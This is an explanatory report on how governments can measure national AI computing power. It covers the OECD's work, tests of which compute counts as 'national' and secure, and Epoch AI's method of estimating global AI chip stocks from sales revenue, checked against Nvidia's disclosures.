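# Measuring national AI training compute, its growth and the time needed to connect new data centers to power

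## Why governments want to count AI computing power

Computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), usually shortened to "compute", is the capacity of specialized computers to develop and run AI models. It is one of the main inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms. Unlike data and algorithms, compute is physical. It consists of chips in buildings that need electricity. Since about 2020, governments and international bodies have tried to find out how much compute each country has, but few governments have a reliable figure.

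About 90 percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Other governments dislike depending on these two countries. Their reasons include protecting sensitive data, keeping access to AI for defense, attracting investment and jobs, and having models that handle their own languages well. Many now fund domestic data centers and supercomputers, and to spend that money sensibly, they need to know how much computing power they already have.

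### Chips, operations and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing many simple calculations at once. Leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $34,000 at release.

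The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (such as an addition) on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can do per second, written FLOP/s. The difference is like that between kilometers and kilometers per hour, but official documents sometimes mix the two up. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), the central official text on this subject, gives the total work needed to train a model in operations per second. Speed also depends on numerical precision. Halving the number of bits the chip uses to store each number roughly doubles its speed, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the number format.

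AI uses computing power for training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers by repeatedly passing data through it. Inference is running the finished model, which applies those fixed numbers to a new input such as a user's question. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but developers train a model only a few times, while users run it constantly. The OECD therefore judged that inference typically takes more computation over a system's life.

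Large training runs need many chips. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations and one chip completes 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. A single chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. Ten thousand chips would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, if they worked as one machine. The chips all adjust the same model and must keep exchanging intermediate results, so engineers connect them with very fast networks. This matters for national statistics because, as the OECD noted, ten supercomputers whose speeds add up to that of one large machine are not equivalent to it.

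Developers have accordingly built larger systems. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and by 2024 the company xAI had put 200,000 into a single system, Colossus. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training computation comes from using more chips, about 33 percent from longer training runs and about 27 percent from faster chips.

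### From the grid connection to usable computation

Turning grid power into a trained model takes several conversions, each with some loss. An imaginary data center with a grid connection of 100 megawatts (MW) uses part of that power for cooling and other overheads. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.25, the site has 80 MW of IT power, the power left for its computers.

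The AI chips get only part of the IT power because the servers and network equipment around them draw power too. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a database of estimated shipments, uses the rule of thumb that a data center draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips. By that rule, the 100 MW site can supply 50 MW of chips, or about 50,000 chips at around 1,000 watts each.

A plain count of chips misleads, because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI therefore converts counts into H100-equivalents (H100e):

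H100e = number of chips × (the chip's rated 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's rated 8-bit speed)

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. If the 50,000 chips at the imaginary site had that speed, the site would have 115,000 H100e.

In practice, chips run below their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If a training run achieved 40 percent of the rated speed, for example, the site would deliver as much computing power as 46,000 H100s running at full rated speed. The OECD's experts had concluded that nobody could define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute", and the H100e is not one. It measures only peak arithmetic speed, the most useful single property, and leaves out memory and networking.

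### Three questions for an industrial planner

A ministry that wants to support domestic AI capacity has to ask how much computing power the country has, how fast that amount is growing, and how soon a new data center could get electricity.

The size of the stock matters most directly for decisions about subsidies. Suppose a government is considering paying for a public machine of 10,000 H100e for universities and start-ups. If the country's researchers can currently use only 2,000 H100e, the machine would let them attempt work they can't do now. But if commercial data centers in the country already have 500,000 H100e, the obstacle is more likely to be price or access, and vouchers for renting existing chips might achieve more for the same money.

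Grid planners need to know how fast AI computing power is growing because new lines and substations take years to build and must be sized for future load. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, doubling every nine months. Leading chips also do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, so the electricity that newly sold chips need grows about 1.8 times per year (2.5 divided by 1.4), or tenfold over four years. If computing power had grown only 2 times per year, the same calculation would give a fourfold increase in electricity needs over four years. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore change the estimate of needed grid capacity by more than a factor of two, and a single country's growth rate can differ from the world's by much more than the difference between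 2 and 2.5.

The wait for power can decide where a company builds a data center. Without electricity, chips sit in warehouses and become outdated. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passes between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A company that receives new chips and then waits two years for a grid connection has lost about half of that period. A site with worse land and more expensive electricity may be the better choice if it can get power next year.

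### The OECD's task force and its blueprint

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, was the first international organization to seriously take up the problem of measuring AI computing power. In October 2020, its one-page concept note *ONE AI Compute Task Force* proposed a group to work out how to measure domestic supply and then collect the data. The group formed in early 2021 under Keith Strier, a vice president at Nvidia. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, joined it and compared compute to electricity and oil, which governments could hardly make policy about without measurements. Karine Perset, an OECD official, said that some member countries were "making large but not necessarily well-informed investments", as VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs of national governments*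 reported in January 2021.

Strier's *OECD AI Compute Taskforce* posed three questions for governments about how much AI compute a country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough for the country's plans. Only the first is on the industrial planner's list above. The OECD later treated growth as something to forecast and monitor. It asked whether a national grid could support future AI needs, but its headline questions didn't cover how long a connection takes. That omission was natural in 2021, because chips and money seemed to be the scarce resources.

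The group's early plans also show how hard the count would be. According to VentureBeat, it intended to exclude military computing, devices outside data centers, and the public clouds of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, from which customers rent computing power on demand. Companies would not have to report anything. Excluding public clouds would have left out much of the computing power that ordinary firms use, whereas the OECD's later counts cover only public clouds. Strier also asked whether compute is "domestic" if a foreign company owns it or if it is located abroad, a question that has no agreed answer.

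Strier and the economist Saurabh Mishra tried to quantify this neglect in *Computing to win*, a 2021 article for the Atlantic Council. The forty national AI plans they examined averaged 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2 percent, dealt with compute. Word counts are a crude measure of attention, and a government may plan its infrastructure in another document. Strier's employer also sells most of the world's AI computing capacity and gains when governments decide that they lack it. But public officials and academics worked on the problem too, and later evidence from people with nothing to sell also suggests that governments have neglected compute.

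The task force became a standing expert group, and its work led to the OECD's 2023 report *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*. The report's best-known finding is that no country had "sufficient data" on its own AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. The report's web page also gives a blunter version without the word "sufficient". The softer wording is more defensible because the report mentions partial stocktakes, including a Canadian needs assessment from 2020 and a British review from 2022.

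The expert group drew on published data, interviews and an online survey with 118 complete responses. Of the respondents, 27 percent said they measured their AI compute capacity, 22 percent used some metrics irregularly, 31 percent did not measure it, and 20 percent did not know. They had some knowledge of the subject and answered largely for their own organizations. The survey makes it plausible that national totals did not exist, because such totals depend on counts that many organizations had not made. The "no country" claim is still a judgment by experts who had looked and found nothing adequate, since the survey did not audit governments.

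In the blueprint the OECD advised governments to plan along three dimensions:

- **Capacity** covers the supply of AI compute and the demand for it, now and in the future.
- **Effectiveness** concerns whether people can make good use of the machines, which depends on skills, laws, research and the cost of access.
- **Resilience** takes in security, sovereignty and sustainability, including ownership, supply chains and the strength of the electricity grid.

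The second heading is there because a country can buy a supercomputer and then lack the engineers to run it well. The OECD also distinguished "scaling up" (a few large systems for training the most complex models) from "scaling out" (many small systems for teaching and ordinary research, as in Thailand and Indonesia). Two countries with the same total computing power could therefore be in quite different positions, and a sensible target depends on which approach a government wants.

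### Whether the finding still holds in late 2026

The OECD's claim that no country has a targeted plan would be hard to maintain today. CNAS counted 185 government-backed AI projects as of June 2026, of which 59 percent concern infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of the disclosed investment. A list of projects is still less than the OECD meant by a plan, which starts from a measure of supply and need.

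The claim about data has held up much better. In a post about its 2025 working paper *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD wrote that countries regard AI compute as a strategic asset "without systematically tracking its distribution, availability and access". The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* had also found that few leaders had the right information on what compute their countries have or will need. Even the new public projects often disclose little about their hardware. In the CNAS index, the entry for a Spanish AI center with a $97 million budget lists neither its chips nor its performance, and the University of Cape Town has not disclosed the type or number of chips in its planned system. Some ministries may still keep good unpublished records.

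Since 2023, organizations outside government have begun publishing national estimates of AI computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI released an explorer that uses customs records to work out where AI chips end up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Official bodies rely on such work. When staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, compared countries' computing power, they used Epoch AI's data and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds.

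Estimates of the share of AI compute outside the United States and China do not yet agree closely. The customs-based shares leave about 18 percent for the rest of the world. CNAS gives the two countries 90 percent together, based on an earlier Epoch AI analysis of large chip clusters, which leaves 10 percent. Both figures could be right because the methods measure different things, but a government outside those two countries cannot tell from them whether it is competing for a share of a tenth of the world's AI compute or of nearly a fifth.

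## Which computing power counts as national and secure

Customs records can show which country a chip went to, but a chip in Finland may belong to an American company and run computations for a customer in Japan. A government that wants to measure its own compute has to decide which chips count as its own, and there are at least four reasonable ways to do so.

### Four tests of "national"

Each test applies to one chip, on one date, for one country:

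- Location: the chip stands on the country's territory.
- Ownership: the chip belongs to a public body of the country, or to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
- Operation: the organization that runs the chip, decides who may log in and could switch it off is a public body of the country or has its ultimate parent there.
- Use: the customer whose programs run on the chip is a person or organization resident in the country.

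The wording about the ultimate parent matters because foreign cloud companies often hold their data centers through local subsidiaries. Counting by subsidiary would treat those data centers as domestic. The building's owner doesn't affect the count, because in colocation one company runs the building, with its power and cooling, and other companies own the computers inside.

A chip's domestic use is the fraction of time that domestic customers rent it, so a chip they rent for 6 hours out of 24 counts as a quarter of a chip. The customer is whoever rents the chip. If a German start-up rents chips to run a chatbot for people all over the world, the use is German. This definition is practical because the operator knows the start-up from its bills but usually doesn't know where the chatbot's users live.

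One facility can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose an American cloud company leases chips from a Japanese bank, runs them in a building in Norway and rents them to a Swedish carmaker. The chips are Norwegian by location, Japanese by ownership, American by operation and Swedish by use, so all four governments could honestly include them in a national total. This causes no double counting if every country applies the same test, but if each picks the test that gives it the largest total, the world total will count the same chips four times.

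International law supports more than one of these claims. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle, which lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The operator's home government therefore has a claim as well. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to provide the government with data they hold abroad. Beyond a legal claim, control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

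Three earlier maps of AI infrastructure that Richardson and colleagues reviewed, including the Tony Blair Institute's, all compare countries by the location of data centers. Outsiders can find a building more easily than they can identify who owns or uses the chips inside, because the owner may appear only in private contracts and operators rarely publish customer lists.

### How often location and operation disagree

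Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing power outside the United States has a foreign operator. They searched 193 countries and found 775 data center projects worth $360 billion in 123 of them. They used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects" or partnerships with large companies to build one. They searched further by hand when the tool gave no clear answer, checked every entry manually and recorded 26 variables per project. They finished collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. The sample includes both existing and planned projects, and it covers supercomputers and clouds as well as ordinary data centers.

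The team coded a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. They started with a list of well-known firms, such as Amazon's AWS, Huawei and France's OVH, then checked whether each firm had that role in the project. Companies that supplied only money or hardware did not count as operators. The team recorded them in a wider category, "any role", which covers operators, sponsors, hardware suppliers and owners. They coded ownership only as public, private or a partnership of the two, so the data can't show who owns the chips. The starting list also includes Equinix, a colocation company, so "operator" sometimes refers to the firm running the building and sometimes to the firm running the computers.

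Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, those operated by US companies accounted for 56 percent of the investment and those operated by domestic companies for 19 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of all investment and almost none of the AI investment, though the researchers expect that public sources miss much of what China builds.

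The study's main finding for other governments is that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the investment, while confirmed domestic operators run 11 percent. The foreign figure appears to include Chinese companies operating inside China. Counting these as domestic gives roughly 49 percent foreign and 15 percent domestic. The remaining 36 percent is a much larger source of uncertainty, because the team could not identify who operates it. Depending on who runs those projects, the foreign share could be between 49 and 85 percent.

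US firms account for about 75 percent of the investment in projects whose operator is known. Domestic operators may well be more common among the unidentified projects, so the US share may be lower there, because a local company running its own data center often gets no news coverage, while a deal with Microsoft or Google does.

When suppliers are also counted, US companies had some role in 68 percent of all investment and 93 percent of AI investment. Every AI project with available GPU information used GPUs designed in the United States. So even an AI data center run by a domestic company probably depends on American hardware.

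Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They take an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and add the US-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Using the AI share of 56 percent instead of 48 gives 0.80. The calculation combines figures that don't fit together well. The 54 percent comes from a count of data centers belonging to hyperscalers, the few companies that operate very large clouds, and does not measure AI chips. The 48 percent is a share of the money in a sample of projects. Some of that money was for data centers not yet built, and 12 percent of the projects had already reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks. The researchers call the result an initial estimate. It is decent evidence that American operators have extensive reach, but the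 exact percentage is unreliable.

### Secure as in "nobody can cut us off"

"Secure compute" can mean assured access, so that no foreign owner, government or supplier can cut the country off. It can also mean protection, so that nobody can steal the models on the machines or sabotage the hardware. A ministry may want both, but they require different evidence, and a facility can be strong on one and weak on the other.

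Threats to access take effect at different speeds. A foreign operator can suspend a customer's account immediately. If a foreign government bans chip exports, the installed chips keep running, and the damage comes later, when the country can't expand or replace them. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) gives the example of the Biden administration's January 2025 caps on exports of AI computing power to most countries. The US government later rescinded the caps, but other countries had seen that it was willing and able to impose them.

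European officials also worry about operators. According to the explanatory text of the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70 percent of the European cloud market. The text warns of foreign laws that compel access to data and unilateral foreign decisions that interrupt service. The proposal would create a single EU system for auditing cloud services and recognizing them at different levels of sovereignty.

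The most detailed official yardstick for assured access is the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, which the Commission first presented in October 2025 to choose cloud suppliers for EU institutions. Evaluators assess a service on eight objectives, including legal exposure, day-to-day operations and the supply chain, and give it a level on each:

- SEAL-0: non-EU parties have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
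- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies, but is hard to enforce because non-EU parties still have exclusive control.
- SEAL-2: EU law applies, with important foreign dependencies remaining.
- SEAL-3: foreign parties have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

A service's overall level is its lowest level on any objective, so a service with SEAL-3 on seven objectives and SEAL-1 on legal exposure is SEAL-1 overall. This rule makes sense for assured access, because a foreign government needs only one way to cut a service off. It makes less sense for the eighth objective, environmental sustainability, which has little to do with being cut off, so a ministry counting compute could leave that objective out.

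SEAL-2, the minimum level in the European Commission's tender, is a fairly modest guarantee. If the foreign technology supplier breaks off relations, the service continues but stops getting updates and security patches. SEAL-4, the highest level, is out of reach, and the Commission concluded that it is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. The Commission also found that checking bidders' self-declarations took a lot of work, so a ministry would probably find it hard to rate every data center in a country.

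### Secure as in "nobody can steal or break it"

The usual scale for protection comes from RAND (2024), an American research organization, which defined five security levels for guarding a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training run and can use the model without its maker's restrictions. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked security experts which attackers could carry out each one. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below it and includes all the lower levels' measures.

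| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of measures an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards at the data center, weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Sweeps for unauthorized devices, tight limits on access to weights, attack tests by an elite outside team, two independent layers of security |
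| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights in use where available, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

To place a facility at SL3, an assessor would want documents for every measure from SL1 to SL3, an inspection to confirm that the measures work as described, and the results of tests in which hired attackers, with access to the design, tried to steal the weights. A record with no known breaches would add little evidence, because RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Most AI companies also don't have to report incidents, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank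 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

Even a thorough inspection of the building would not be enough, because the developer might keep a second, badly guarded copy of the weights elsewhere that a thief could take. Many of RAND's measures also concern the developer's staff, software and offices. Strictly speaking, a data center on its own can't be "at SL3", though it can have the features a tenant needs to reach SL3. A national count should probably record whether it has those features.

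The higher levels are also more disputed. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the best ones. RAND called its lists neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an assessor who awards a high level is making a judgment that other competent people might reject.

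In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. For data centers that only run finished models, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) now sets out an SL5 design that engineers could build today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Because the design is for inference, it does not show whether a large training cluster could reach SL5.

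An assessor needs separate evidence of protection against sabotage, because RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights. An attacker who can't steal the weights could still shut down a data center by destroying its cooling system. According to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), Iran has already targeted data centers with drones. The assessor would look at physical defenses, backup power, spare parts, and whether the same work could move to another site.

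### Official standards in 2025 and 2026

IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers and judged that the facilities under construction were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It urged governments to act early because building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

The US government has begun to write such a standard. In July 2026 its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until late September. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies new threats. It covers only the computing environment (access, management, computation and storage), and excludes the site perimeter, the building,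 the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff. Guo and Tomlinson describe a framework for the whole facility as an ongoing effort.

The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) scheduled for the same month suggests what may follow. It lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, an SL5 "overlay" (a set of extra requirements on top of an existing standard) and a security framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All three were works in progress, not official rules. Until an AI-specific standard exists, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, recommends adapting a proven baseline such as NIST's.

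Europe was no further along in June 2026, when the European Commission noted that the EU had still not adopted the cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services that its cybersecurity agency had been developing. Governments also have not settled who would do the checking. A separate RAND report on compliance outlines several options, including government enforcement for high-risk developers, a government program that approves suppliers for federal use, and an industry body that certifies its members. A ministry that wanted to count protected compute in late 2026 would most likely have to commission its own assessments.

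### Four hard cases

Suppose an American company owns and runs a cloud campus in Spain. For Spain, the campus passes on location, fails on ownership and operation, and passes in part on use, because Spanish customers rent some of the chips and customers elsewhere rent the rest. Assured access is weak. Because the American parent has full control, SEAL-1 seems the natural rating. The company might raise it to SEAL-2 by setting up a separate European entity to run the campus and giving customers control of their encryption keys. Protection could still be better than at a small domestic provider because, as RAND points out, organizations get many safeguards simply by using a large cloud company. If the operator were French, the campus would pass on operation for the EU but still fail for Spain, so anyone counting compute must also state whose compute they are measuring.

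A Gulf campus with US chips is harder to classify. Egan describes plans from May 2025 for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The campus meets the location test. Whether it meets the ownership and operation tests depends on the contracts. If an Emirati company bought the chips and an American cloud company ran them, the campus would meet the ownership test but not the operation test. A site that large in a country of about ten million people would probably serve mostly foreign customers, so most of its capacity would fail the use test.

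Access depends on continued American approval, since Washington could stop the chip shipments at any point. At the earlier ratio of about 50,000 chips per 100 MW, the campus has room for roughly 2.5 million, which would take about five years to import even if every chip went there. The security terms were still unsettled in July 2025. IAPS considers data centers outside the West especially vulnerable, and RAND warns more generally that model weights are much harder to guard in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operations against organizations on their soil.

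The Gulf case also shows why a government may want to count chips in another country. If an American company operates the chips, the United States can claim some authority over the campus without owning any of it.

Suppose a Danish drug company rents chips in an American cloud company's data center in Sweden. These chips count as Danish by use, but not by location, ownership or operation. If the company instead bought its own chips and put them in a Swedish colocation building, they would also count as Danish by ownership, and by operation if its own staff ran them. A statistician who looked only at buildings in Denmark would miss this compute, although the company's research may depend on it.

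The renter's access depends on its contract, Swedish law and the provider's home government. The renter can spread the risk by using several providers in several countries, which a single domestic data center cannot offer, but this helps less than it seems if all the providers are American. For protection, the renter has to rely largely on what its provider is willing to prove.

A state supercomputer is owned by a public body, which runs it inside the country and gives its time to the country's own researchers, so it passes all four tests, apart from any hours that go to foreign partners. But if its chips are American, access is not fully assured. Although no foreign company can lock the researchers out, a foreign government can block spare parts and the next upgrade. On the European scale, which the Commission designed for cloud services and not for supercomputers, SEAL-3 requires that member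 states have no exposure to export controls. A strict reading would therefore leave the machine at SEAL-2, the same level that a well-separated American cloud might reach. Because two facilities with the same rating can carry quite different risks, a ministry should record what each facility depends on as well as its level.

Public ownership is not strong evidence of security either. A university machine with hundreds of users and an open research culture may be a poor place to keep valuable model weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen.

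### One country, several totals

An imaginary country has an example of each of the four cases. An American company owns and runs a cloud campus there with 100,000 H100e, and domestic customers use 40 percent of it. A domestic investor owns a second campus with 60,000 H100e. An American company operates it, and domestic customers use 25 percent of it. Domestic firms rent 30,000 H100e abroad from foreign companies. The state runs a supercomputer with 10,000 H100e for its own researchers. All the chips are imported, and nobody has assessed how well they are protected.

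Clancy and Naugle propose measuring AI sovereignty partly as a country's sovereign computing power divided by its total computing power. They present the ratio as notional, and its value depends on what "sovereign" means. If the total is the 170,000 H100e located in the country, the ratio is 0.41 when "sovereign" means domestically owned and 0.06 when it means domestically operated. A ministry that records each facility's location, owner, operator and users separately can calculate any of the totals below without choosing one in advance.

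| What the ministry counts | What it includes | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Both campuses and the supercomputer | 170,000 |
| Ownership | The second campus and the supercomputer | 70,000 |
| Operation | The supercomputer | 10,000 |
| Use | Domestic customers' share of everything, including rentals abroad | 95,000 |
| All four tests | The supercomputer | 10,000 |
| All four tests, with no reliance on foreign chips | Nothing | 0 |
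| All four tests, with protection at SL3 | Unknown until someone assesses the supercomputer | 0 or 10,000 |

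## Estimating the stock from chip sales

A ministry needs a count of chips to fill in a table like the one above. Chip companies rarely publish how many they sell, but they do publish revenue. A company that earned $10 billion from a chip priced at $25,000 must have sold about 400,000 of them. Epoch AI used this method to build what is probably the most complete public estimate of the world's AI compute. The revenue and the price take a lot of research to work out.

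### From revenue to H100e

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and discloses more than its competitors, so it is the best example. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's quarterly "compute" revenue, which covers AI chips and some of the server parts around them but not networking equipment. This revenue totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI then subtracts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services.

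The next step is to divide the revenue among chip types. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown, but its executives give investors hints. For example, they said that Blackwell, the generation released in late 2024, made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. The previous generation, Hopper, consists of the H100 and the H200, which has more memory. Hopper brought in roughly 80 percent of the revenue in 2023 and 2024.

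Then the model divides each type's revenue by its average price. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, so Epoch AI used press reports and analysts' estimates to arrive at a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024. The average price also depends on how many customers buy bare chips and how many buy complete servers, which by one estimate cost 38 percent more than the eight chips inside them. Nobody outside Nvidia knows the exact mix, so Epoch AI made its price ranges wide enough to allow for that.

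A rough version of the calculation for that fiscal year, with 3 percent taken off for software and a price near the middle of the range, is:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million Hopper chips

Epoch AI's full model works quarter by quarter and gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

The model then converts the chips to H100e. The H100's rated speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed, and a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5. The last step adds up all chip types and all quarters since 2022:

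Total H100e = sum of (hardware revenue × the chip type's share ÷ its average price × its speed relative to the H100)

The estimate depends heavily on how revenue is split between chip generations. A billion dollars of revenue represents about 35,000 H100e if it came from Hoppers, but about 67,000 if from Blackwells at $37,000 each. To allow for errors in inputs such as this split, the model repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Its output is the median result and a 90 percent interval.

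### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the method by disclosing sales figures. He said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion and shipped 3 million Blackwells, not counting sales to China. The Hopper figures imply an average price of $25,000 per chip.

| | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
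|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e (at 2.5 per Blackwell) | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The Hopper counts are close, but the revenue figures differ. Epoch AI's split assigns about $126 billion to Hoppers, compared with Huang's $100 billion. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean about 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. An average price near $30,000 gives about 4.2 million, which fits much better. Some of the extra revenue may have come from server parts or other chip generations. Some may also have come from the L40, a weaker data center chip that the model excludes, though one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 to 3 billion for 2023. Huang's $100 billion also looks rounded.

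The match on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had raised its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's figures.

Rounding cannot explain the Blackwell gap. Huang said 6 million, counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Counted that way, the model's 2.54 million chips would round to about 5 million. The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving about $8 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would remove the Hopper surplus and close nearly half of the Blackwell gap. The assumed Blackwell prices may also be too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions than the model assumes. The cheaper versions are also slower, so in that case the error in computing power is smaller than the error in the chip count. Epoch AI did not resolve the difference. An error of 7 percent is quite good for a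 world total.

### Companies that disclose less

Google publishes no sales figures for its TPUs, but it buys them through the chip designer Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips. Broadcom's revenue from AI hardware was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom chips made up roughly 65 percent of that, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the costs of silicon, memory and packaging and then allows for Broadcom's profit margin. With a gross margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. The method gives a median price of $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same money.

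Estimates of a single company's chips can be badly wrong. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, extrapolating from two of its large data centers. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, so the excess was equivalent to about 0.7 million H100e, only about 5 percent of the world total at the time. But if one country's AI compute consisted mainly of Amazon chips, a ministry using the January estimate would have overestimated the national stock by nearly a factor of two.

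For Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, Epoch AI compares outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at just 200,000 chips, but that number may cover only chips made entirely in China, without parts from Taiwan or foreign memory. Even if it does, Epoch AI's interval is probably too narrow, because the analysts disagree so much.

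Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes its unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, of which about 7,200 were small chips for devices outside data centers. The other 110,000 each run at about 26% of an H100's speed, for a total of roughly 29,000 H100e. Even a large percentage error in this figure would barely change the world total.

### About 20 million H100e

In January 2026 the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The chips alone, without servers or cooling, would have drawn over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI has since estimated that chips sold through the end of 2025 total about 20 million H100e, with more than half of that capacity sold in 2025. The total excludes chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups, which together probably make up less than 10 percent of the world's stock.

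Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. The same spread around the total would give a range of 13 to 30 million H100e. The lower end is hard to believe because Huang's figures alone come to about 11.5 million by October 2025, before adding Nvidia's later sales or any chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Errors for different companies should also partly cancel, so the range for the total is probably narrower.

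Nearly all of this comes from one research institute, so independent checks would be valuable. One such check is to calculate how many silicon wafers and memory chips the estimated sales would have needed and compare those numbers with what suppliers could produce. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this as a way to validate the sales model.

The total is also nearly a year old. Google's TPUs alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If total sales have kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 per year, the stock at the end of 2026 is more than twice as large as a year earlier.

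### Who owns the chips

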